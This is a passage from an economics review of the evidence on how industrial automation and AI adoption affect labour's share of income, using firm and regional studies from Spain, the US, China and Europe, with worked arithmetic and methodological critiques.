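# Automation, AI adoption and labour's share of income: the evidence from firms and sectors

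## What labour's share is and how automation can change it

Labour's share is the part of a firm's, an industry's or a country's income that goes to the people who work there. The rest goes to owners and, through taxes, to the state. For much of the twentieth century economists treated the split as nearly constant, and in 1939 John Maynard Keynes called its stability "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics. However, *Estimating the US labor share* (2017), by Michael Giandrea and Shawn Sprague of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found that the American share fell by about two percentage points between 1947 and the turn of the century, and faster after that. The latest American figure, 53.0 per cent for the third quarter of 2026 in the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), is the lowest since the series began in 1947.

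Automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that workers did before, is one suspected cause. Most of the evidence on the share itself concerns industrial robots, machine tools and office software, and predates generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request. Economists use the same definitions and largely the same theory for generative AI as for the older technologies.

### Five quantities and one sum

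A firm's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. A bakery that sells bread for 300 and spends 200 on flour, electricity and packaging has value added of 100, and that 100 is all there is to divide between workers, owners and taxes. Payroll cost is everything the firm spends on employing people, so it includes benefits and employer contributions as well as wages. Employment is the number of people on the payroll. The wage level, as this calculation uses it, is payroll cost divided by employment. The labour share is payroll cost divided by value added. (Some studies divide by sales instead, which turns out to matter.)

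Labour's share depends on workers' total pay, not on how that pay is divided among them. A chief executive's pay and a cleaner's pay both count as labour income, so a firm could replace ten clerks with three higher-paid engineers and report the same share as before.

Dividing both payroll and value added by the number of workers gives an identity, true by arithmetic whatever one believes about technology:

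labour share = average pay ÷ value added per worker

so that, for small changes,

% change in share ≈ % change in average pay − % change in value added per worker

A hypothetical firm of ten people has value added of 100 and a payroll of 60. It automates part of its work and keeps everyone, and its value added rises to 120 and its payroll to 66. Average pay has risen by 10 per cent, from 6 to 6.6, but value added per worker has risen by 20 per cent, from 10 to 12, so labour's share has fallen from 60 to 55 per cent. The rule of thumb gives a fall of 10 per cent, but the actual fall is 8.3 per cent (5 points out of 60), because the approximation is less accurate for changes this large. The table compares this case with other possible outcomes for the same firm.

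| | People | Value added | Payroll | Average pay | Value added per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 100 | 60 | 6.0 | 10 | 60% |
| Automates, keeps its staff | 10 | 120 | 66 | 6.6 | 12 | 55% |
| Automates, wins customers and hires | 15 | 180 | 99 | 6.6 | 12 | 55% |
| Automates and lays off two | 8 | 120 | 52.8 | 6.6 | 15 | 44% |
| Has a bad year and cuts pay | 10 | 80 | 54 | 5.4 | 8 | 67.5% |

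In the third row, employment rises by half, pay per worker by a tenth and payroll by 65 per cent, yet the labour share falls. In the last row, everybody is poorer but the share rises. So a finding that AI adopters hire more people or pay them better does not show whether labour's share has risen or fallen. The bad year in the last row is realistic, because pay adjusts more slowly than output. In the three quarters after the end of a recession, the US share has dropped by about 1.3 percentage points on average, as output recovers ahead of pay.

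The identity also holds for whole economies, provided it includes prices. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, US hourly compensation outside farming rose by 4.5 per cent, output per hour by 2.1 per cent and the price of that output by 4.1 per cent. Subtracting the growth in output per hour and prices from the growth in compensation gives a fall in labour's share of about 1.7 per cent, or a little under one percentage point.

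The popular chart of pay lagging behind productivity is also a poor guide to labour's share because of how it adjusts for prices. It usually deflates pay by consumer prices and output by output prices, and the two indexes diverge over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes virtually all of the American gap between pay and productivity from the early 1970s to 2000 to that divergence. In the fifteen years after 2000, the fall in labour's share accounted for slightly more than half of the gap.

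### The task model

Most economists who work on automation now use the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in a series of papers, building on earlier work by Joseph Zeira and others. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the most recent full statement of the model, with a smartphone as its running example. Designing the phone, making the chips, assembling the parts, tracking stock and selling the phone are all tasks, and the firm gives each one to whichever worker or machine does it more cheaply. A worker's cost per unit of a task is the wage divided by the amount of the task the worker completes. A machine's cost works the same way, but many tasks have no suitable machine, so people do them whatever the wage. Labour's share is the value of the tasks people do as a fraction of the value of all tasks.

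In the model, automation means introducing a machine to do a task that no machine did before. Most of the model's distinctive results come from distinguishing this from improvements to existing machines.

When the machine takes the task over, the income that workers earned from it goes to the machine's owner. This is the displacement effect. The task also becomes cheaper. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of the theory and evidence, combines the two into a formula for the firm that automates, holding market wages fixed. With one kind of worker it reads:

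% change in share ≈ −d + (1 − λ) × s × d × π

Here d is the percentage of labour's tasks that machines take, s is the initial labour share, π is the cost saving on each automated task as a fraction, and λ measures how easily production can substitute one task for another. If the share is 60 per cent, machines take 10 per cent of labour's tasks, each of those tasks becomes 30 per cent cheaper, and λ is 0.5, tasks mostly complement one another and the displacement term is −10 per cent. The second term is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 × 0.3, or +0.9 per cent, because a cheaper task takes up less of the budget and leaves a larger part for the tasks people still do. The labour share therefore falls by 9.1 per cent, from 60 per cent of income to about 54.5 per cent.

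The fall in total cost can't fully offset the effect of lost wages on labour's share, as an extreme case shows. Suppose the machine is free and the firm needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. Before automation, workers receive 60 out of total costs of 100. They then lose the 6 that the automated tasks paid, and total cost falls by the same 6. Workers now receive 54 out of 94, or 57.4 per cent, down from 60 per cent.

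Automation also lowers the firm's costs, so it can charge less, sell more and employ more people in the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect. In the numerical example, total costs fall by 1.8 per cent (0.6 × 10 × 0.3), and the effect on employment depends on how much customers respond to the lower price. If a price cut of 1 per cent brings 3 per cent more orders, Restrepo's formulas give a 3.6 per cent rise in sales and a 5.5 per cent fall in employment. If it brings 7 per cent more orders, sales rise by 10.8 per cent and employment rises by 1.7 per cent. The labour share falls by 9.1 per cent in both cases because the market wage is the same and sales per worker rise equally.

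Automation can raise or lower wages across the economy. The productivity effect raises demand for everyone's labour, while displacement lowers demand for the people whose tasks have been automated. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) restates the model with one kind of worker. Its equations likewise have two opposing terms for the effect on the wage, but both terms for the effect on labour's share are negative. According to Restrepo, the displaced group's real pay falls only if the machine saves little money and the workers also have trouble moving to other tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save little money "so-so" technologies.

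The basic model assumes that every employer pays the going market wage, so automation at the ten-person firm could not by itself raise pay there by 10 per cent. If pay did rise that much, either the market wage rose, the firm replaced some of its staff with more skilled people, or it is sharing its gains with its existing workers.

### New tasks

In the task model, new tasks for workers counteract automation, which on its own would have been shrinking labour's share since the first power loom. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, by which a new task that people do better than machines always raises both the demand for labour and labour's share. Programming and robot maintenance are examples.

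New kinds of work account for a large share of employment, though the share is hard to measure. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports an estimate by David Autor and colleagues, from eight decades of US census job titles, that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had titles that did not exist in 1940. The pace at which new work appears is much less certain. In the same data, titles added during the 1990s account for 11.4 per cent of labour input in 2000. Jeffrey Lin, using a different catalogue as the baseline for each decade, had earlier estimated that new work made up 4.4 per cent of employment that year. Job titles are also an imperfect measure of tasks, since an old title can cover wholly new work.

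In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear and at about 60 per cent if new tasks keep pace with automation. These are simulation results, and the strength of the offset from new tasks is an assumption. Still, the 20-point gap comes from how quickly new tasks appear, which nobody can forecast.

Much technology fits neither description. A better drill makes a worker faster at drilling, and new inventory software may replace old inventory software. Acemoglu and colleagues find that improvements like these, which don't shift tasks between workers and machines, have small effects on the labour share that can go either way. They also warn against the word "augmenting", because a tool that makes people faster at their present tasks can lower their pay if customers don't want much more of what they produce. Many AI assistants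 look more like the drill than like a robot welder, and the model gives no firm prediction about their effect on the labour share.

### The elasticity of substitution

An older approach leaves out tasks and models output as produced directly from labour and capital. In this approach, how labour's share changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how strongly firms switch between labour and capital when their relative price changes.

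If machines become 10 per cent cheaper relative to workers, the effect on labour's share depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. When σ is 0.5, firms use about 5 per cent more machinery per worker. This is not enough to offset the lower price, so spending on machines falls relative to wages and labour's share rises. When σ is 2, firms use about 20 per cent more machinery per worker, so spending on machines rises relative to wages and labour's share falls. When σ is exactly 1, the extra machinery offsets the lower price and labour's share stays the same. This is the Cobb–Douglas case, which was the default in growth theory for decades. It assumes that labour's share is constant, so it rules out the decline that economists later had to explain.

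Estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1. *AI and jobs*, a review of the theory and evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), contrasts Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who find a value above 1, with Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who find one below. Much of the disagreement arises because Karabarbounis and Neiman assume that other technical change is unrelated to movements in the price of capital, and Oberfield and Raval do not. The review adds that "capital" in these estimates covers so many kinds of equipment that they reveal little about AI in particular.

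*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital. In its model, more AI lowers labour's share whenever σ between labour and AI is above 1, but lowers the wage only when σ is above roughly 3. Between those values, the wage rises while labour's share falls, as in the ten-person firm. With σ set at 2, and with hours and other capital held fixed, 10 per cent more AI capital raises output by 1.38 per cent and the wage by 0.35 per cent, so labour's share falls by the difference, 1.03 per cent. The arithmetic is sound, but the value of 2 is a modelling choice, not a measurement of how firms use AI.

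Restrepo shows that, in the task model, automation lowers the adopting firm's labour share whether σ is above or below 1. The elasticity describes how firms respond to changes in input prices, whereas automation changes which tasks machines can do. Low estimates of σ therefore count against the claim that *cheaper* machines explain the fall in labour's share, but not against the claim that robots explain it by taking over tasks.

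### Markups

The share can also fall with no change in technology whatever. A markup is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. If every unit costs the same to make, and counting a normal return on capital as a cost, then

labour share = labour's part of total cost ÷ markup

In the earlier example, the firm has ten workers before it automates. If it buys nothing from other firms, its sales equal its value added of 100. It pays 60 to workers and 30 for the use of its capital, and keeps 10 as pure profit, so its markup is 100 divided by 90, or 1.11. A rival then closes, and the firm can raise its prices by 9 per cent without losing any customers. Its sales rise to 109, while its payroll stays at 60 and its capital costs stay at 30. The markup rises to 1.21, and labour's share falls from 60 to 55 per cent.

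That is the same 55 per cent as after automation, even though no worker lost a task and the firm installed no machines. Someone looking only at the firm's accounts would see value added per worker rising in both cases and might well attribute it to better technology.

### How studies try to separate causes

Since several causes leave the same trace, nearly every study discussed in the later sections relies on one or both of two statistical devices.

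Firms that adopt AI often differed from other firms before they adopted it. In the US in 2014, employees received 74 per cent of value added in professional and business services and 23 per cent in finance and real estate, so comparing a bank that uses AI with a consultancy that doesn't would not isolate the effect of AI. Fixed effects address this by comparing each firm with its own past. For example, if labour's share falls from 40 to 38 per cent at a firm that adopts AI, and from 70 to 69 per cent over the same years at a firm that never does, the gap between them afterwards is 31 points. Firm fixed effects remove the lasting difference in level and year fixed effects remove changes common to both firms, leaving an estimate that labour's share fell one point more at the firm that adopted AI.

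This method does not control for other changes within a firm at the time of adoption. For example, a company that wins a large order may buy software because it now has the money, while its sales grow faster than its payroll for a year. Labour's share of the company's income then falls because of the order, but the method attributes the fall to the software.

Researchers use instrumental variables to try to separate the effect of adoption from other factors that influence both adoption and the outcome. They look for something that pushes some firms towards adoption and affects the outcome only through adoption, then use only the part of adoption that this push explains. In work that Restrepo reviews, Acemoglu and Restrepo studied US industries in the 1990s and 2000s and used the fact that advances in Japan, Germany and other European countries drove the spread of robots. Progress in German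 robotics makes an American car plant more likely to buy robots, and it has nothing to do with whether that plant won a big order. The weak point is always the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through adoption. If the same advances also made German carmakers stronger competitors, American plants would lose sales for a reason unrelated to their own robots, and the method would wrongly attribute that loss to the robots. Data can make such an effect look unlikely but cannot rule it out, so readers have to judge each instrument on its merits.

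Researchers hold four views on how automation and AI affect labour's share. One is that automation lowers it, because machines have been taking over tasks faster than new ones appear for people. Another, based largely on evidence from Chinese listed companies, is that AI raises it, because firms that adopt AI hire more skilled staff and their payrolls grow faster than the income they produce. A third, based mostly on data from Europe and the United States, is that AI has so far barely changed pay or payrolls in the firms that use it. The fourth is that the long decline in labour's share has mainly other causes, such as higher markups, the growth of firms that always had low labour shares, trade, and the way statisticians count income.

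## The view that automation lowers labour's share

Economists who hold this view start with a single firm. A machine takes over part of the work, output per worker rises by more than pay, and the owners receive the difference, which has to cover the cost of the machine. The firm may be hiring at the same time, like the ten-person firm in the earlier example.

Surveys in Spain, the United States and China record which manufacturers own automation equipment, and researchers in all three countries find that workers receive a smaller share of income at the more automated firms. The only large AI study in this line of research covers European regions up to 2017 and measures AI by counting patents.

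### Output grows faster than payroll

The longest record is Spanish. Since 1990 the SEPI foundation in Madrid has surveyed about 1,900 manufacturers a year, and every fourth year the firms report whether they use robots in production. About 6 per cent did in 1990 and more than 20 per cent in 2014. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, followed these firms until 2016. They left out any firm that already had robots when it joined the survey, which leaves 4,446 firms, of which 644 later adopted them. (Seventy of the 644 kept switching back and forth, and the main estimates exclude those too.)

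Compared with similar firms that did not adopt, adopters raised output by 20 to 25 per cent within about four years and employed around 10 per cent more people. Average pay did not change measurably. Payroll fell by 5 to 7 percentage points as a share of the value of production, which is roughly a fifth of the adopters' average share of 28.5 per cent over the whole period, before and after adoption. Adopters were no more likely than other firms to carry out collective dismissals. Koch and colleagues note that a study of French firms found much the same results.

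Koch and colleagues call this fraction the labour-cost share, but it is a payroll-to-revenue ratio, because they divide by the firm's total output without subtracting what it buys. This ratio can fall while the labour share stays the same. Suppose a firm has sales of 100, purchases of 50 and a payroll of 28.5, which makes its labour share 57 per cent. It then buys in more components, and sales rise to 120 and purchases to 70. The payroll-to-revenue ratio drops by nearly five points, to 23.8 per cent, while the labour share remains 57 per cent. Firms that grow as fast as the Spanish adopters may well be buying more from suppliers, so the fall of 5 to 7 points in the ratio does not show that their labour share fell by as much.

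The reported fall also seems large given the other findings. If output rises by 25 per cent, employment by 10 per cent and pay per head not at all, the ratio of payroll to output falls by 12 per cent, from 28.5 per cent to about 25, or three and a half points. A few extreme values may explain why the reported fall is larger. Among the firms that never used robots, the ratio has a mean of 34 per cent and a standard deviation of 48 points, which is only possible if some of them had payrolls larger than the value of their output, and such firms can move an average a long way. Both calculations give a fall, but I would not rely on the larger number.

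In the United States, more automated plants also spent a smaller share of their output on pay. In *Automation, Labor Share, and Productivity*, Dinlersoz and Wolf (2018) used a 1991 US Census Bureau survey of about 10,000 plants. The survey covered five industries, from metal products to instruments, which together employed 43 per cent of the country's factory workers. Managers reported how much their plants relied on 17 technologies, including robots, computer-controlled machine tools and computer-aided design, and how much they had invested in them. Dinlersoz and Wolf averaged the answers into an index from 0 to 5. Payroll was 29 per cent of the value of shipments at the bottom of the index and 24 per cent at the top.

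Production workers account for all of that difference. They received 17 per cent of revenue in the least automated plants and 9 per cent in the most automated. Everyone else, from managers to clerks, received 12 and 14 per cent respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Among plants of the same industry, size and age, those with a 10 per cent higher automation index had 1.2 to 1.4 per cent more output per production worker. Production workers' pay was only 0.8 to 0.9 per cent higher, so their share of revenue was 0.4 to 0.8 per cent smaller. Dinlersoz and Wolf found the same pattern, in many cases a stronger one, when they measured the share against value added instead of shipments.

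### Separating the machines from the firms that buy them

The Spanish firms that adopted robots were already larger and more productive than other firms before they had any. A firm whose output was one standard deviation higher was about 7 percentage points more likely to adopt, which is a big difference given that only 15 per cent of the firms ever did. A simple comparison of firms with and without robots would therefore largely compare big firms with small ones.

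Koch and colleagues dealt with this by using firm fixed effects and by weighting firms according to their estimated chance of adopting, given their sales, growth, productivity, research spending, exports and foreign ownership the year before. An adopter with a 20 per cent chance of adopting counts five times, and a non-adopter with the same chance counts 1.25 times. After weighting, adopters and non-adopters look similar on all these characteristics.

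As a check, they tested whether firms that would adopt four years later were already growing faster. With the controls in place, they found no statistically significant difference. However, the estimates were still 5 and 7 per cent extra output, with wide margins of error, so these firms may already have been growing faster.

Neither fixed effects nor weighting can solve the problem of the large order, and the Spanish data contain hints of it. Koch and colleagues separately estimated that robots raise productivity, meaning output for given amounts of labour and capital, by only about 0.4 to 1 per cent for each year of use. Gains of that size can't account directly for a 25 per cent rise in output. Lower prices may have brought in many more customers, or some of the firms may have been expanding anyway.

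Takeovers can have a similar effect. Leone (2023), in *Multinationals, robots and the labor share*, found that Spanish manufacturers bought by multinationals between 1990 and 2017 systematically adopted robots, expanded abroad and paid a smaller share of income to labour. New owners change much besides the machinery, so it helps that Koch and colleagues control for foreign ownership and drop firms after a merger. But firms that adopt robots under their existing owners make other changes too. The Spanish adopters also reorganised their workforces afterwards.

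The American evidence is weaker on cause, because the Census Bureau measured this kind of automation only once. Dinlersoz and Wolf could not observe plants as they automated, but they followed the surviving ones to 1997 and 2002. In plants with a 10 per cent higher index in 1991, production workers' share of revenue grew by 0.7 to 0.8 per cent less over the following years. The effect is modest (about a tenth of a percentage point for a plant that starts at 17 per cent), but it is in the expected direction and changed little when they corrected for plants that closed. These data cannot rule out the possibility that well-run plants both automate early and keep cutting labour costs for other reasons.

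A policy that makes machines cheaper for some firms than for others comes closer to an experiment. In 2015 the Chinese government launched Made in China 2025, an industrial programme that includes subsidies covering part of the cost of manufacturers' automation equipment. Local governments set their own rules, and by October 2016 at least 70 provinces, cities and counties had published strategies. Some cities paid only for robots built in China, and some capped the budget, so late applicants could miss out. Two firms with the same use for a robot could therefore face quite different prices.

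Cheng, Drozd and colleagues (2021), in *The Future of Labor*, used these subsidies as an instrument. Their data come from the 2018 round of a Wuhan University survey, whose interviewers visited manufacturers in five provinces and copied figures for 2015 to 2017 from their accounts. The sample has 1,618 firms. They define automation equipment as industrial robots and computer-controlled machine tools. The outcome is the labour share proper, payroll over value added. They subtracted the subsidies from value added so that the grants themselves would not depress the share.

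Cheng and colleagues first estimated how much more a firm invested in automation, per production worker, for each extra percentage point of subsidy, controlling for differences between cities and between industries. They then related the change in the firm's labour share between 2015 and 2017 to the part of the investment that the subsidy explained. Multiplying the two estimates from their preferred version implies that the labour share fell by about 0.27 percentage points for each percentage point of subsidy. The average subsidy was about 11 per cent of the purchase price, which implies a fall of about three percentage points at a typical subsidised firm.

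That number is based on few firms. Only 171 bought automation equipment in those years, only 37 received a subsidy for it, and the regressions use 143. The first-stage F statistic measures how strongly the instrument affects adoption, and economists usually want it to be at least 10. It exceeds 10 in two of the twelve versions that Cheng and colleagues report, including the preferred one, where it is 14.9. However, the standard errors for the preferred version are identical to those for a different measure of the subsidy, probably because of a copying error. If the printed standard error is right, the F statistic is about 6.6. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which published the paper, *The Future of Labor*, lists it as a March 2021 working paper, and the text is labelled "preliminary".

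The instrument must also affect outcomes only through robot adoption. A city that subsidises robots for its carmakers may also offer them cheap land or loans. City and industry effects would not control for this, because the support goes to one industry in one city. Cheng and colleagues found no sign in the programme's official documents that officials favoured particular firms, and their results held after controlling for firm size and political connections. These checks are more reassuring about favouritism towards single firms than about support for a whole local industry.

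### What an elasticity of 3.8 means

Cheng and colleagues use the same two steps to derive an elasticity of substitution of 3.8, with a range of 3 to 4.5 across their versions. This elasticity applies to the choice between two ways of doing a production task. In their example, either a worker with a hammer or a robot alone can nail two pieces of material together. The worker and the hammer form a bundle, with each accounting for a fixed share of its cost, and the robot is a substitute for that bundle.

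Suppose that automation equipment becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to the bundle. Firms then use 0.9^−3.8, or 1.49, times as much of it per unit of the bundle. Each unit costs 10 per cent less, so spending on automation relative to spending on the bundle rises by 34 per cent (1.49 × 0.9 = 1.34). The table gives the same calculation for other elasticities. Its last column uses a hypothetical firm that initially spends 50 on production workers, 25 on their ordinary equipment and 25 on automation.

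| Elasticity | Automation used, relative to the bundle | Spending on it, relative to the bundle | Production workers' part of these costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11% | no change | 50% |
| 3 | +37% | +23% | 47.2% |
| 3.8 | +49% | +34% | 46.0% |
| 4.5 | +61% | +45% | 45.0% |

An estimate this high is compatible with other economists' estimates of an elasticity below 1 between labour and capital as a whole, because capital as a whole includes buildings, lorries and hammers, which people need to do their work. Cheng and colleagues repeated their analysis for ordinary machinery and found no significant effect on the labour share, though they caution that the subsidies may not have changed investment in such machinery.

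The estimate of 3.8 depends partly on an assumption. To calculate the elasticity from the regression, Cheng and colleagues need the labour share these firms would have had without automation, which nobody can observe. They use 60 per cent, the value at which their model best reproduces the growth of the automating firms. The same regression gives 3.05 with the textbook share of 66 per cent, and would give about 4.5 with 57 per cent, the share in Chinese manufacturing in 1997. The conclusion that the elasticity is above 1 holds for all these values, because it depends on the finding that subsidised investment lowered the labour share.

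Cheng and colleagues also consider what would happen if automation equipment became 80 per cent cheaper, as by some estimates it has since the 1990s. Scaling up their result implies that the labour share of automating manufacturers would fall by 21 percentage points. They rightly tell readers to treat this figure with caution. It extrapolates from two years of data and subsidies of about 11 per cent to a much larger price change over several decades, and it holds wages and other prices fixed.

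The raw figures in the survey are much less dramatic. Weighted by size, the labour share of the automating firms fell by 2.2 percentage points between 2015 and 2017. Across all the firms, most of which bought no automation equipment, it fell by 2.6 points. When Cheng and colleagues apply their elasticity in a model of the whole sample, the share falls by 4.1 points at automating firms and by 1.0 point overall. So even if the elasticity is right, automation explains less than half of the fall in the sample, and something else lowered labour's share at the firms that did not automate.

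Automating firms produced less than a quarter of the sample's value added, which keeps the overall effect small. The Philadelphia Fed warns in its summary of the study that the effect could grow if more firms automate. The number of robots per 10,000 Chinese factory workers rose from 25 in 2013 to 187 in 2019. The Fed also connects the Chinese result with American manufacturing, where labour's share fell from about 60 per cent in 1960 to 40 per cent in the 2000s, but Cheng and colleagues did not test their estimate on American data.

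### AI patents in European regions

Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, looked for an effect of AI itself in 273 regions, including those of the UK, from 2000 to 2017. They counted the AI patent applications filed by each region's applicants at the European Patent Office, in fields such as machine learning, image recognition and speech recognition. From these counts they built a stock of applications per worker, writing off 15 per cent of the accumulated stock each year. They then related this measure to employees' pay as a share of regional value added, which averaged 52 per cent.

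The regression includes region and year fixed effects. It also includes the previous year's labour share, because pay and output take time to adjust. About a fifth of the gap between the labour share and its long-run level closes each year, so half of an effect occurs within roughly three years. Minniti and colleagues report long-run elasticities, which measure the effect once adjustment is complete.

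With no other controls, the elasticity is −0.014, so 1 per cent more AI patents per worker is associated with a 0.014 per cent lower labour share. Controlling for output per worker, physical capital and research spending changes the elasticity to −0.011. It is −0.005 when patents and capital are divided by value added instead of by the number of workers, and −0.016 when patents in all other fields are also controlled for.

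Minniti and colleagues translate elasticities of −0.005 to −0.016 into a fall of 0.5 to 1.6 per cent in the labour share for every doubling of AI patents. This overstates the fall, because they multiply the effect of a 1 per cent increase by 100, and that method is accurate only for small changes. With an elasticity of −0.014, a doubling multiplies the labour share by 2^−0.014 = 0.990, a fall of about 1.0 per cent rather than 1.4. The corrected range is 0.35 to 1.1 per cent, or roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of regional income. The error grows with the size of the change. For an increase of one standard deviation, which nearly quadruples the average patent stock, they report a fall of 4.1 per cent, but the exact figure is 1.9.

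The estimated fall due to AI over the whole period is 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points. The calculation is hard to follow because it divides by the average labour share, when a change in percentage points requires multiplying by it. Under any interpretation, AI patents account for at most a few tenths of a percentage point.

Controlling for total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, shrinks the estimate from −0.014 to −0.011. Some shrinkage is expected on this view. If AI lowers labour's share by raising output faster than pay, higher productivity is part of how it does so. Comparing regions at equal productivity excludes that part of the effect, so the smaller estimate does not prove that the larger one was spurious.

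There is a second, less interesting reason to distrust the productivity control. Minniti and colleagues calculate total factor productivity as

ln A = ln Y − S × ln L − (1 − S) × ln K

where Y is output, L labour, K capital and S the labour share. The quantity they want to explain therefore helps to determine one of the controls. Two regions with identical output, workforces and capital would have different measured productivity if their labour shares differed. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prefer output per worker, which also gives −0.011. The productivity data cover fewer regions, too (236 against 278), so part of the change may come from the sample.

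The drop to −0.005 has a similar cause. In that version, value added is the denominator of both the labour share and the patent measure, so yearly swings in a region's output move both ratios in the same direction. This pushes the estimated relationship in the positive direction and may hide part of a negative effect.

Patents in other digital technologies, and patents in general, are associated with a higher labour share in most of these regressions. Minniti and colleagues take this as a sign that AI differs from earlier innovation, from which workers received part of the gains. They may be right, but the regions that specialise in AI are largely the same ones that specialise in computing and telecommunications, so it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of the other two technologies.

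The main objection is that a patent records an invention, not its use. A firm in Munich can patent a system that factories in Spain install, and a bank can use AI every day without patenting anything. Minniti and colleagues try to account for use by controlling for each region's physical capital per worker, but that figure includes houses, roads and vehicles, so it is a poor measure of AI use.

The median region also had only 0.7 AI patents per million workers. Doubling that would add less than one patent per million workers, yet by these estimates it would lower labour's share of regional income by up to half a percentage point. One invention could hardly have that effect through its use in local firms. The patents are more likely a proxy for something broader, such as a region's shift towards digital business.

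AI patents may also reflect tax accounting. Companies can register patents in a low-tax country and book the profits there, which lowers labour's share of that country's income whether or not anyone there works with AI. Ireland has one of the largest falls among the twenty countries for which Minniti and colleagues calculate an effect, at 0.17 to 0.60 points. Region fixed effects would not control for this accounting practice, because it grew during the period.

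### From factory robots to generative AI

The patent data end in 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT, and Minniti and colleagues state that the data do not cover generative AI. The factory studies cover robots and machine tools. Anyone who uses this evidence to predict how language models will affect labour's share is therefore extrapolating from other technologies.

The argument that AI will lower labour's share as earlier automation did has some force. In the task model, the adopting firm's labour share falls when a machine takes over a task, whether the machine is a welding arm or a program that answers customers' letters. On this reasoning, the studies of robots in Spain and machine tools in China test a general mechanism that will also apply to AI.

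However, the effect in the Spanish data seems to depend on the kind of machine. The firms also reported whether they used computer-controlled machine tools, computer-aided design, or central computers that link several systems. Koch and colleagues found that firms employed more people after adopting any of the three, but only robots brought a significant fall in the payroll-to-revenue ratio. Computer-aided design is probably the closest thing in these surveys to an AI assistant, since a trained person uses it at a desk to work faster, and the ratio stayed about the same after firms adopted it. The Spanish result is also somewhat at odds with the Chinese study, which counts both robots and computer-controlled machine tools as automation.

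Generative AI also affects different workers from factory automation. In the American plants, automation was associated with a smaller share of revenue for production workers, but not for office staff, engineers and managers. Generative AI mostly does the kinds of tasks this second group does. Perhaps their share was no smaller in 1991 only because machines could not yet do those tasks, in which case AI will now affect office workers as robots affected production workers. The factory studies cannot settle this because none of the machines they covered could write or reason.

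Firms also pay for AI differently from robots, which affects their measured labour share. Suppose a firm with value added of 100 and a payroll of 60 automates work worth 6 in pay. If it buys a robot, value added stays at 100, because spending on equipment is not deducted from value added, and the labour share falls to 54 per cent. If it instead pays 4 a year for an AI subscription, the fee is deducted, so value added falls to 96 and the labour share to 56.3 per cent. Workers lose 6 in pay in both cases, but with the subscription, part of the income that replaced their pay goes to the AI supplier, and a study of adopting firms would miss it.

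## The view that AI raises labour's share: studies of Chinese listed companies

Most studies of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen find that firms with more AI spend a larger share of their income on staff, the reverse of what the factory surveys show for robots. The studies attribute this to hiring. A manufacturer that adopts AI to predict demand or inspect parts by camera hires engineers and data specialists, who earn more than its average employee. It lays off few existing staff, so its payroll grows faster than its income.

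The firm of ten people in the earlier example has value added of 100 and a payroll of 60. If it hires two engineers at 9 each for an AI project that raises value added to 125, its payroll rises to 78 and labour's share rises from 60 to 62.4 per cent. The amount left for the owners also rises, from 40 to 47. Labour's share rises because the engineers are paid 18 of the 25 that the project adds, or 72 per cent, which is more than the firm's previous labour share of 60 per cent. If the project had added more than 30, labour's share would have fallen.

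In the task model, building and running AI systems is new work for people, which raises labour's share. A company that builds its own system instead of subscribing to a supplier's also spends much of its AI budget on salaries. The Chinese company data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they cover machine learning, image recognition and similar systems, but almost no generative AI.

Other studies support the hiring part of the argument. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Labor Market* (Li, Li and Guo, 2024) found that listed firms using AI between 2012 and 2021 had more employees. *The Level of AI Technology in Enterprises and Changes in Labor Demand* (Chen, Han and Zhang, 2025) reports that firms that adopt AI seek more people for non-routine mental work and fewer for routine jobs.

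### Counting AI terms in annual reports

Zhu, Chen and Zhang, in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, used 34,105 firm-years (each is one company's figures for one year) from 2008 to 2022, excluding financial companies. To measure AI, they counted how often 221 terms, from "deep learning" to "fingerprint recognition", appeared in the part of the annual report where managers discuss the business. They took the logarithm of the count plus one, which keeps companies with no mentions in the sample. Their main outcome is the payroll-to-revenue ratio (cash paid to and for employees, divided by revenue), which averages 13.2 per cent.

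Companies that write more about AI have a much higher ratio. With controls such as size, debt and profits, the coefficient is 0.0150. It drops to 0.0023 when Zhu and colleagues add fixed effects for firm, year, industry and province, so about 85 per cent of the association came from lasting differences between companies and from changes common to all of them. The remaining association is still statistically significant, at more than four standard errors from zero.

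Zhu and colleagues interpret the coefficient of 0.0023 as a rise of 2.3 percentage points for a 10 per cent increase in AI, or 17 per cent of the average ratio. They multiply the coefficient by ten, but the AI measure is a logarithm, so an increase of ten units means multiplying the count by about 22,000. A 10 per cent increase is 0.095 units, which gives a rise of 0.0002 (0.0023 × 0.095), or 0.02 percentage points, about a hundredth of the published figure.

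| Change in AI mentions (count plus one) | Estimated rise in payroll as a percentage of revenue |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent more | 0.02 points |
| Twice as many | 0.16 points |
| 3.3 times as many (one standard deviation) | 0.28 points |
| From no mentions to 92, the highest value in the data | 1.04 points |

One standard deviation is a reasonable measure of a large but realistic difference between companies, and it corresponds to a rise of about 2 per cent of the average ratio. A company with revenue of 1 billion yuan would increase its spending on staff from 132 million yuan to 135 million. Even a company that went from never mentioning AI to the top of the range would have less than half the rise that the paper attributes to a 10 per cent increase.

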